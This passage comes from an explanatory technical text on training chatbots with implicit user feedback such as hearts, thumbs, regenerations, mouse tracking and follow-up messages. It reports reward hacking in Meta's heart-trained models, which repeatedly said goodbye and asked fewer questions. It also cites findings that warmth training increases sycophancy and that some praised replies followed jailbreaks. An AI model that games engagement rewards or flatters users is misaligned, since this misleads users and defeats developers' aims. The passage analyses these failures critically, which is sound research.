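| User replied with 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. Choosing replies that would keep the user talking brought no gain and made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly. The researchers suspect that provocative replies keep users talking because annoyed users write back. Choosing replies that would get joyful answers halved the share of controversial replies, though the researchers warn that this could steer a chatbot away from serious subjects such as injustice.

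Each percentage describes only 200 replies, so the rise in controversial ones from 17% to 24.5% amounts to 15 replies. The researchers also collected a second hundred human judgements only for signals that had done well in the first hundred, which tends to exaggerate those signals' lead over the others. They tried a more ambitious label, the number of messages the user would send in the rest of the conversation, but no classifier could predict it with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that one reply has little influence on how long a conversation lasts.

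Chai aimed for longer conversations. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. The model wrote four responses for each turn, and a reward model chose which one to show. In a 30-day A/B test, the researchers assigned separate groups of new users to reward models trained on different labels.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
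|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All the changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model, so a 30.3% increase in retention (the share of users who come back) means that about 13 users stayed for every 10 who would have otherwise. The reward model that predicted whether users would continue the conversation lengthened conversations most. The one that predicted whether they would regenerate a response barely affected length but raised retention twice as much.

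Conversation length also depends on how quickly the service responds. When Chai added a one-second delay to its responses, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

The amount of user data mattered more than the size of the reward model. Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. This is a strong commercial argument for implicit feedback, because a popular app collects such data for free.

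The evidence comes from a company that profits from longer conversations. The paper still has "X%" in place of some results. It also reports no measure of whether the responses became more manipulative, hostile or harmful, which is a serious omission given what Pang and colleagues found.

Return visits are closer to what a company wants to know, but they are hard to train on. Chai had to keep each group on one system for a month to measure them, and a user who returns on day 30 has seen too many responses for the return to be attributed to any one of them. People may also return out of habit, because of notifications, or because they have no alternative. Developers therefore tend to train on a quicker signal and use retention as a test. Han and colleagues chose hearts for Meta AI partly because hearts were linked to retention.

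In these experiments, the researchers only selected among responses from BlenderBot and Chai's model and did not train either model with reinforcement learning. Selection limits the damage a bad signal can do, because picking the best of 20 samples makes any given reply at most 20 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, and Pang and colleagues caution that it would need safeguards to keep the model from exploiting their imperfect classifiers.

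### Mouse movement and gaze

People move the mouse without effort as they read on a computer, and a webcam can estimate where they are looking. Chang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to ask language models about topics from Wikipedia. After removing workers whose data or summaries were poor, they had 1,336 questions from 59 workers. Software recorded mouse position and estimated gaze about ten times a second.

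For 695 of the questions, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. Models that tried to predict this choice from only the text of the question and answers were right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing, probably because the answers came from strong models and rarely contained obvious errors. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% when it also had features from the mouse and gaze recordings. Useful features included how long workers spent on each answer and how far they read, since people tended to finish the answers they liked.

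The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features by training on all the data, including the test questions. Without that step, accuracy was 61%. The remaining gain of five or six points may be real, but it applies to a choice between two answers, and most chat products show only one. When the researchers tried to predict a worker's 1-to-5 rating of a single answer, their model explained only about 5% of the variation.

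They also used the predicted choices to train eight small models with DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. Text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12, and predictions that used mouse data but not gaze data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy. Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by only 0.11. The researchers suggest that the predictions worked better because each included a confidence level, which their version of DPO could use.

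The mouse recordings probably reflect scrolling as well as interest. Workers had to move the mouse to scroll through long answers, and the mouse followed their gaze closely only for medium and long answers. Reading time is also ambiguous, because a confusing paragraph takes longer to read than a clear one. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, which ordinary users don't have to do. Mouse data is also unavailable on phones. The researchers acknowledge that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

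### Silence is not disapproval

Whichever signal a developer picks, most answers will lack it. Suppose users like 600,000 of a million answers but click thumbs-up on only 1,000 of the ones they like. If the developer labels those 1,000 as good and the rest of the million as bad, users liked 599,000 of the 999,000 answers labeled bad, so about 60% of the negative labels are wrong.

Irvine and colleagues used the opposite convention and counted every response that a user didn't regenerate as satisfactory. This also counts as satisfactory the responses that bored users but didn't prompt them to click. Neither rule follows from the data, because the logs don't record when a user reads a response, dislikes it and moves on.

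Mislabelled silence does less harm than one would expect from the 60% figure, provided that every liked answer has the same chance of a reaction. In the example that chance is 1 in 600, so a reward model that learns to predict reactions will score each answer at 1/600 of the probability that the user likes it. The answers are still ranked in the right order, and the developer can undo the shrinkage by dividing $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, by 600. The scores will be noisy, though, because the reward model learns from only 1,000 positive examples among 999,000 others.

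### People who react are not typical

Some answers are more likely to get a reaction than others, so ranking answers by their reactions can put them in the wrong order. This is selection bias, and it arises because the users and moments that produce feedback are not typical. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 users a snippet of code and another 1,000 some personal advice, and the developer counts how many users copy each answer. More users will probably copy the code, even if the advice is just as helpful, because they need to paste code somewhere to use it.

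| | Code snippets | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers users liked | 500 | 800 |
| Chance of copying a liked answer | 40% | 5% |
| Copies | 200 | 40 |
| Weight per copy (1 ÷ chance) | 2.5 | 20 |
| Weighted total | 500 | 800 |

Users liked the advice more often but copied it a fifth as often. A model trained on copies would learn to answer a worried user with something that looks like code. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each reaction by the probability that it would occur, called its propensity. Each copied piece of advice then counts as 20 liked ones, because users copied only one in 20 of those they liked, and the totals match what users liked. The same correction works for differences between groups of users. If teachers click thumbs-up ten times as often as nurses, each nurse's click should count ten times as much as a teacher's.

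Weighting makes rare reactions very influential. The number of times users copy advice would typically vary by about six in either direction by chance alone, which is equivalent to about 120 liked answers after weighting. For code, the weighted chance variation is about 27 liked answers.

A greater difficulty is that the developer doesn't know the propensities. If she assumes that users copy 10% of the advice they like, its weighted total drops to 400 and code scores higher again. She can't tell from the logs which rate is right, because 800 liked answers copied 5% of the time and 400 copied 10% of the time both produce 40 copies. She could ask a random sample of users whether they liked the answer, much as Chai asks for ratings on a fraction of responses, but some would ignore the question, and those who answer may not be typical either.

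### Estimating preference and readiness to react together

Wang and colleagues propose learning users' propensity to act along with their preferences. They assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is inclined to act. For each prompt and answer, one estimator predicts the probability $p$ that the user likes the answer, and another predicts the probability $t$ that she is inclined to act. The predicted chance of a copy is $p \times t$.

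If the user copied the answer, she liked it. If she didn't, there are three possibilities: she liked it but wasn't inclined to act, she was inclined to act but didn't like it, or neither. The method assigns each uncopied answer to all three groups in proportion to their probabilities. The probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

$$w = \frac{p(1-t)}{1 - pt}$$

Suppose the current estimate of $p$ is 0.6. If $t$ is 0.1, as it might be in casual conversation, $w$ is 0.57, so the missing copy barely lowers the estimate. If $t$ is 0.9, as it might be for a command the user wants to paste, $w$ is 0.13, so the missing copy is strong evidence that she didn't like the answer.

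The preference estimator then trains on these partial labels, with $w = 1$ for copied answers, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w_i \log p_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

over all $N$ answers. A matching loss trains the estimator of $t$, and the two steps alternate. Here $w_i$ stays fixed while the estimators update.

The researchers prove that this loss equals, on average, the one a developer would use if she knew every user's true preference. But the proof assumes that the group probabilities are already correct, and the logs alone aren't enough to ensure this because they only show whether a copy happened, which depends on the product $p \times t$. An answer with $p = 0.8$ and $t = 0.05$ has the same chance of being copied as one with $p = 0.4$ and $t = 0.1$. The two losses are also mirror images, so as published they don't determine which estimate is the preference and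 which is the readiness to act.

The researchers tested the reward models on simulated user reactions rather than real ones. They took three public datasets in which annotators or GPT-4 had scored answers, converted the scores to good or bad, and hid most of these labels to imitate users who don't react. They then measured how well each reward model predicted the hidden labels, using $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions explain.

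| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting, still counting silence as dislike | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Joint estimation of preference and readiness | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The new method did much better than the simple approach and slightly better than the best existing alternatives. Weighting alone hardly helped, because it left the false dislikes in place. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward model and tested it on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. It responded safely 93% of the time with the new reward model, 91% with the best alternative and 84% with the simple approach.

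The simulation was easier than a real product would be. A simulated user's chance of reacting depended only on whether the answer was good, so the simulation left out the difference between factual answers and open conversation that motivated the method. The researchers tested reaction rates for good answers only between 10% and 90%, while the rate in the example of the million answers was 0.17%. The method also assumes that copying an answer always means approval, which the researchers name as a limitation.

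### Learning from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but users typically see one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed *KTO*, which trains on single answers labeled only good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size.

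Like DPO, KTO has no separate reward model. It takes the reward of an answer to be how much more likely the policy has become to write it than the starting model was:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average of this quantity over all the answers the policy might give, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. A logistic function then turns the difference into a value:

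$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U \, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad answers count. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy, writes the training loss as the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$ over the labelled answers, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for each answer's label.

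For a good answer with $\beta$ and $\lambda_D$ both equal to 1 and the reference point at zero, the loss is 0.5 at the start. It falls to 0.33 when the policy is twice as likely to write the answer as it was at the start, and to 0.09 when it is ten times as likely. The logistic curve is steepest near the reference point, so an answer affects training most when its probability is close to its starting value, and has little effect once the policy has made it much more or much less likely. This may limit the effect of a mistaken click when the rest of the data clearly contradicts it.

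Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters without needing pairs. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. They made most of their data from existing comparisons by labelling the winner good and the loser bad, although they say KTO's success doesn't depend on this. They tested imbalance by cutting the number of good examples, whereas in a product like Chai, bad ratings are the scarce ones.

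KTO's loss covers only labeled answers, so in the example of the million answers it would use the 1,000 with a thumbs-up and ignore the other 999,000. This avoids counting silence as dislike, but a developer who relies on it is assuming that the answers people reacted to, and the people who reacted, resemble the rest. If most of the people who click are programmers, the model will learn what programmers like.

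Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that the weights could follow a more complex scheme for importance sampling, the family of techniques that includes inverse-propensity weighting. A developer could then correct for uneven click rates by giving a thumbs-up from someone who rarely clicks more weight than one from someone who clicks often. But she would have to estimate how rarely each person clicks on answers they like, which can't be determined from the clicks alone.

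## Training Meta AI on heart reactions

Han and colleagues counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, without trying to estimate how readily each user reacts, and relied on two other rewards to limit the damage. Their paper covers the whole process, from choosing a signal to testing the trained models on live users, and all its figures come from Meta.

### Why hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". To check the link, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how many prompts they had sent and how often they had generated images.

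For every additional 10 percentage points of replies that got a heart, users' odds of staying were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs-down. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so 8% higher odds means, for example, that about 52% of users stay instead of 50%.

These are correlations. Someone who already enjoys the app is likely both to click hearts and to come back, and controlling for first-day activity removes only part of that effect. A 10-point rise in the heart rate is also far more than training could achieve. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of replies, and the most heavily trained model in the experiment raised that rate by 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The regression gives a modest reason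 to prefer hearts to thumbs, but the paper reports no retention figures from its live test.

### Predicting a heart

A random million replies would contain about 1,000 hearts, too few to learn much from, so the researchers oversampled replies with hearts until they made up 100,000 of the million training examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a yes-or-no label for whether the reply got a heart. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, called P[Love], on these examples to predict the probability of a heart.

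Oversampling makes hearts look far more common than they are. The odds of a heart are 0.1/0.9 in the training data and 0.001/0.999 in the app, so a classifier that fits the training data well inflates the odds by a factor of

$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999} \approx 111$$

Dividing the predicted odds by 111 gives the real odds that a reply gets a heart. A score of 10% means a real chance of about 0.1%, which is average for a reply, and a score of 50% means about 0.9%. The correction never changes the order of two replies, so a developer who only wants to rank replies doesn't need it.

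On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, P[Love] reached an AUROC of 0.85, so a randomly chosen reply with a heart outscored a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. Its scores were barely correlated with length (0.10), which matters because models easily learn to write longer answers if the reward favours them.

The 0.85 probably overstates how well the classifier can judge replies, though. Some conversations attract hearts whatever the chatbot writes. A user thanking the chatbot after a long talk about a break-up is more likely to click a heart than a user converting euros to pounds. A classifier can score well by recognising the kind of conversation, but reinforcement learning needs it to rank several replies to the same prompt.

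Han and colleagues tested something close to this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They randomly deleted one reply from each pair and labelled the other good or bad according to whether it had won. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. But because the deletion was random, the prompt gave no clue to the label. In Meta AI's logs the prompt gives a strong clue, so the experiment suggests that a reward model can learn from single labelled replies, but not whether it can do so when the prompt helps predict the label.

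P[Love] also gave low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely react to them with a heart. Filtering such cases out with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Three rewards and three sets of prompts

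All three versions of the model gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one, where it made up about 23% of the total weight.

Each reward was also used only on its own prompts, which were adversarial requests for safety and messages from real users for hearts. The idea comes from Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, an earlier Meta paper on training one model for many tasks. They argue against applying the same weighted sum of rewards to every prompt, because a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary requests but can produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Separate prompts limit each reward model to the kind of request it was trained to judge.

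The weights in a weighted sum also mean little unless the rewards vary by similar amounts. Helpfulness scores in the Meta study averaged about 1.5, while P[Love] scores averaged below 0.03. If the two were added with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, helpfulness would determine nearly every comparison. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes how training with GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, drifts towards whichever reward varies most. It proposes rescaling each reward by its variance.

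Separate prompts avoid that difficulty but, as the paper describes the setup, neither the helpfulness model nor the safety model scored replies to the heart prompts. The weights only determined how much each of the three tasks counted in training. On the heart prompts, only the KL penalty and whatever the model had learned from the other two tasks discouraged charming but useless replies.

The training used best-of-4 sampling. The policy wrote four replies to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the update made the highest-scoring reply more likely. The updated policy then wrote the next four. The researchers ran about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128, which took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

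Repeating this process has a much larger effect than picking the best of four once. Suppose that 5% of a model's replies contain a farewell and that the reward model always ranks those highest. The chance that at least one of four replies contains a farewell is 19%, so if the model learned to imitate the top-ranked replies exactly, 19% of its replies would contain one. A second round would raise this to 56%, and a third to 96%. The KL penalty and the other tasks slow this down, but a small preference in the reward can still make a behavior common.

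### What the scores predicted and what users did

Before using P[Love] in training, Han and colleagues checked whether it could predict live results. They had ten earlier versions of the chat model, none optimised for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten models the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The researchers propose blocking the release of any model whose score falls, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, safety and facts. They warn that slower signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

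The live test randomly assigned each user to one of the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. The table shows the results alongside the paper's offline measurements.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
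| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. Average P[Love] scores had risen 18% and 33%, and both predictions are within the live results' margin of error. So the classifier still predicted hearts reasonably well after the model had been trained against it.

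The 28% gain amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million replies. Still, 99.87% of replies got no heart, and the test can't show whether people liked those replies more or less than before.

Han and colleagues also treat each prompt as an independent trial, which is doubtful because one enthusiastic user may send 50 prompts and give out five hearts. They report a 95% interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million for the moderate version and 187 to 374 for the aggressive one. If hearts typically came in pairs from the same person, the variance would roughly double, and an increase of about 18% would be enough to make the moderate version's gain statistically insignificant. The aggressive version's gain is much safer, because the variance would have to be about nine times as large for it to lose significance. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, a later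 Meta paper about chatbots that play characters, by averaging each user's activity before comparing the groups.

Among the ten most common uses of Meta AI, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Hearts had also been most common in these areas in the training data, so the selection bias in who reacts, and when, affected the result. The most visible change was in tone, which the researchers call positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks. Reply length barely changed.

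### Learning to say goodbye

Both versions trained on hearts began to end conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies, such as offers of further help. When a user of the aggressive version typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

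This happened because people often give a heart as a polite gesture when they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. P[Love] learned this association correctly, but it was a mistake to treat it as causal, as though saying goodbye made a conversation good.

The extra farewells can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. Per million messages, the aggressive version sent about 20,800 more containing "bye" and received 280 more hearts. If the extra farewells earned hearts at twice the usual rate, as in the training data, they would account for about 2 percentage points of the 28% gain. The rest must have come from the warmer tone and other changes that are harder to count.

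Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking, meaning repeated goodbyes, only in the aggressive version. Their other evidence separates the two versions less clearly. More than half of the increase in "bye" had already happened at a weight of 0.1, and so had the fall in follow-up questions. In one of their examples, a user says hello. The baseline asks how the user is and offers help, while the moderate version replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

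The loss of questions may matter more than the added farewells. A chatbot asks questions to find out what someone wants when the request is vague, but a question invites the user to type an answer instead of clicking a heart. A reward based on hearts therefore discourages one of the better ways to learn user intent.

### What the hearts cost

The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, according to the paper. These percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the Bradley-Terry formula can convert differences in score into probabilities. With the moderate version's drop of 0.07 points, the helpfulness model gives the baseline's reply about a 52% chance of being preferred, and with the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points, about 56%. This is a small loss for any one reply, but it is an average over all the test prompts,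 whereas the gain in hearts comes from very few replies.

Safety also got slightly worse. Unsafe replies on the safety test rose by more than a point in both versions, while unnecessary refusals changed little. The paper gives no intervals for these figures. The researchers say that the goals of earning hearts and staying safe conflicted in training, while hearts and helpfulness mostly improved together. They consider some trade-off unavoidable with a fixed amount of training.

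The paper gives no figures on whether the cheerful versions were less accurate, a notable gap because P[Love] judged facts poorly. Evidence from elsewhere suggests they could have been. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a University of Oxford study, adapted five language models, including ones from OpenAI and Meta, to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models gave more wrong answers and more bad medical advice. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, one of them entertained the idea instead of rejecting it. Those models were trained for warmth more directly than Meta AI was, so the effect on Meta AI may have been a different size.

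### Making helpfulness a constraint

Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, raising the heart score only if the helpfulness score stays high, instead of mixing the two rewards linearly. They expect the helpfulness model to penalize a "bye" only when the user isn't leaving.

Suppose a user writes "thanks!! wait how do i undo it", and the chatbot has three possible replies. Each sum in the table is the reply's helpfulness score plus a weight times its chance of getting a heart, in percent.

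| Reply | Helpfulness | Chance of a heart | Sum, weight 0.1 | Sum, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the steps | 2.0 | 1% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Gives the steps and a kind word | 1.9 | 3% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Only says a loving goodbye | −1.0 | 9% | −0.1 | 3.5 |

The kind reply gets the highest reward when the weight on hearts is 0.1, and the goodbye does when it is 0.5. If replies must score at least 1.5 for helpfulness, the goodbye is excluded and the kind reply gets the highest reward at any weight. Meta's actual setup had no helpfulness score on the heart prompts, so the goodbye would have had the highest reward at any weight above zero.

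Researchers have developed several versions of this idea. Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm of the answers below a limit. The equivalent for hearts would be

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{heart}}] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] \geq h$$

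where $h$ is the lowest acceptable average helpfulness. In practice, the algorithm adds the two rewards as $r_{\text{heart}} + \lambda \, r_{\text{help}}$ and changes $\lambda$ as it goes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains the usual procedure, which alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$ according to how far the policy misses the limit. If helpfulness falls below $h$, $\lambda$ grows until the policy recovers. If helpfulness is comfortably above $h$, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. The developer chooses an acceptable level of helpfulness, which is easier to justify than a weight.

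A limit on the average still lets some bad replies through if others make up for them. A stricter alternative is to test every reply. *ReCode* (2025) does this for programming by counting a learned score for the quality of the model's reasoning only if the program passes its tests. If the reasoning score were simply added to the test result, the model could inflate that score without writing better code.

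Xu and colleagues had already used constraints on individual answers, and their experience suggests why helpfulness would be harder to use as a constraint. Their training separates answers that meet every requirement from those that fail any, then favours the high-scoring answers in the first group. Scripts or language models check the requirements, because a reward model sometimes gives high scores to wrong mathematical solutions or needless refusals. With ordinary PPO, scores on two coding benchmarks dropped sharply after a certain number of steps, while scores with the constrained method kept improving. A script can check whether code runs or a sum is right, but whether a goodbye was welcome is a matter of judgement, which Meta's proposal would leave to a model of annotators' preferences. The constraint would keep heart reactions from moving the model away from what annotators call helpful,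 even where the annotators are wrong.

### Meta's later work on character chatbots

Nie and colleagues, whose models power the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trained classifiers on several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They concluded that these classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

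As with the goodbyes, part of the reason was that users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery and wishes for a good night are common. They also skipped the reaction when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and reacted to the concrete answer that came later, so the classifier scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. Reaction rates differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, that a classifier could predict reactions well by detecting the use. The classifier also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns, which fits the doubt about what the 0.85 in the heart study measured.

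They therefore made annotators' preferences the main reward and kept only two user signals, continued conversation and thumbs-up. They used these signals to help rank sampled replies for supervised fine-tuning, but not in the reinforcement learning reward.

They also limited how far any reward could push the model. The twelfth version of their chatbot had beaten its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts according to the reward model, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In a live test, average engagement among users who engaged at all fell by 2.9%, though the paper doesn't define this measure. The researchers took the 70.7% as a sign that the model had overfitted to the reward, and now aim for a win rate of about 60% and allow at most 65%.

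Another experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that fixing the reward may not be enough to stop repeated goodbyes. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn any reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Similarly, a chatbot may be more likely to say goodbye if it has already done so. The researchers now also clean up the conversations they use as training prompts.

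## Learning from what users write back

Few Meta AI replies received a heart, and a heart doesn't show what the user liked. Users write another message far more often, and that message may contain both a complaint and part of the correction, as in "add numbers" or "that's wrong, she was born in 1867." But most follow-up messages are just the user's next request, so the developer first has to pick out the ones that contain feedback.

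### From a complaint to a training pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why her town should build more cycle lanes, gets three general paragraphs and replies "add numbers". To learn from this, a developer has a language model decide whether the reply is feedback on the previous answer and, if so, what kind, such as a correction, a request for more detail or thanks. If the user wasn't satisfied, a model rewrites the first answer, this time with figures on accidents and traffic. The developer then trains with DPO on both answers, with the rewrite marked as better, or with supervised fine-tuning on the rewrite alone.

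The prompt in the training data is the user's first message, without the follow-up "add numbers". If the follow-up stayed in the prompt, the model would only practise revising on request, which it can already do. Leaving it out teaches the model to supply figures unasked, so a follow-up can teach the model what users want but don't say. The main risk is that the next person who asks about cycle lanes may not want figures. None of these steps includes checking the figures, which the rewriting model may have invented.

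### Which messages count as feedback

Most of this research uses two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS), which *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares. WildChat holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for sharing them. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test models against each other. Its conversations are shorter than WildChat's and contain more odd or badly defined tasks.

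Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta paper, had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages into five kinds.

| Kind of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.1% | – |
| New request | 40.4% | 55% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.5% | 36% |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.8% | 7% |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | 2% |

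In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used another model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from the same log, and it labelled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Both studies found that praise is rare, probably because satisfied users leave without replying. Their complaint rates differ by a factor of two, mainly because they define complaints differently.

Jin and colleagues count any revised prompt as a re-attempt with feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how the different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues treat the second question as a sign that the first answer fell short. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement and label the earlier answer as good. The same message can therefore mark an answer as a failure in one dataset and a success in the other,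 without anyone asking the user which label is right.

Jin and colleagues' prompt may also inflate their figure. It gave GPT-4o the user's initial request and current message, but not the chatbot's answer. In a long conversation on one subject, nearly every message can look like another attempt at the original task, which may explain why they classed 83% of messages after the fifth turn as re-attempts with feedback.

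Liu and colleagues labelled about 109 conversations by hand. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on whether a message was praise, a complaint or neither (a kappa of 0.74). GPT-4o-mini, using a prompt they had improved, matched the hand labels only 55% of the time on full conversations. Only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints.

One model may label a message unclear even though another classified it as feedback. Peng and colleagues had already removed neutral reactions from their dataset, but when Kongsilp (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model grade the rest in *Learning through Discernment*, it labeled about half of them unclear. Kongsilp also trained a small detector on the original labels, and it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with over 90% confidence. Later versions learned from reactions written to cover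 such cases. All versions can output "unclear", in which case the chat model learns nothing from that attempt.

Sincere praise can also be a bad guide for training. Liu and colleagues scored 6,000 user messages for toxicity, and messages whose answers earned praise scored slightly higher. When they read the messages, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into doing what its developer has forbidden, and the users were encouraging it to go on. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these there were. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of slightly higher quality than average, so the problem depends on why people use the service.

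### Meta's rewrites and user profiles

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They favor real conversations partly for their variety. They took 500 examples from each of three datasets, converted each example into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between examples. WildChat, which contains real conversations, scored 0.865, against 0.751 for HH-RLHF and 0.848 for HelpSteer2, two widely used datasets of annotators' preferences. The lead over HelpSteer2 is small, so real logs may not always be much more varied than good annotated data.

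They didn't want to train on the output of OpenAI's models, so they kept the users' messages and replaced the answers with new ones written by Llama 3.1 8B. As a result, the users' complaints respond to answers that are no longer in the data. A user who asked ChatGPT for more numbers may now seem to be criticising a Llama answer that has plenty.

The same Llama model then rewrote each answer that had received feedback. It was told to keep the rewrite about the same length unless the user wanted more, and to stay within safety rules whatever the user suggested. A language model also used each user's history to write a profile of up to five points on how that user likes to be answered. The profile was included in the prompt during DPO so that the model could learn to connect a person's general habits with particular complaints. Judging by their profiles, 85% of a sample of 5,000 users preferred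 serious, formal answers and 5% preferred casual, humorous ones, which is nearly the reverse of the tone Meta AI learned from hearts.

Many requests get no feedback. For each of these, the model generated 64 answers, and a reward model with access to the user's profile scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair.

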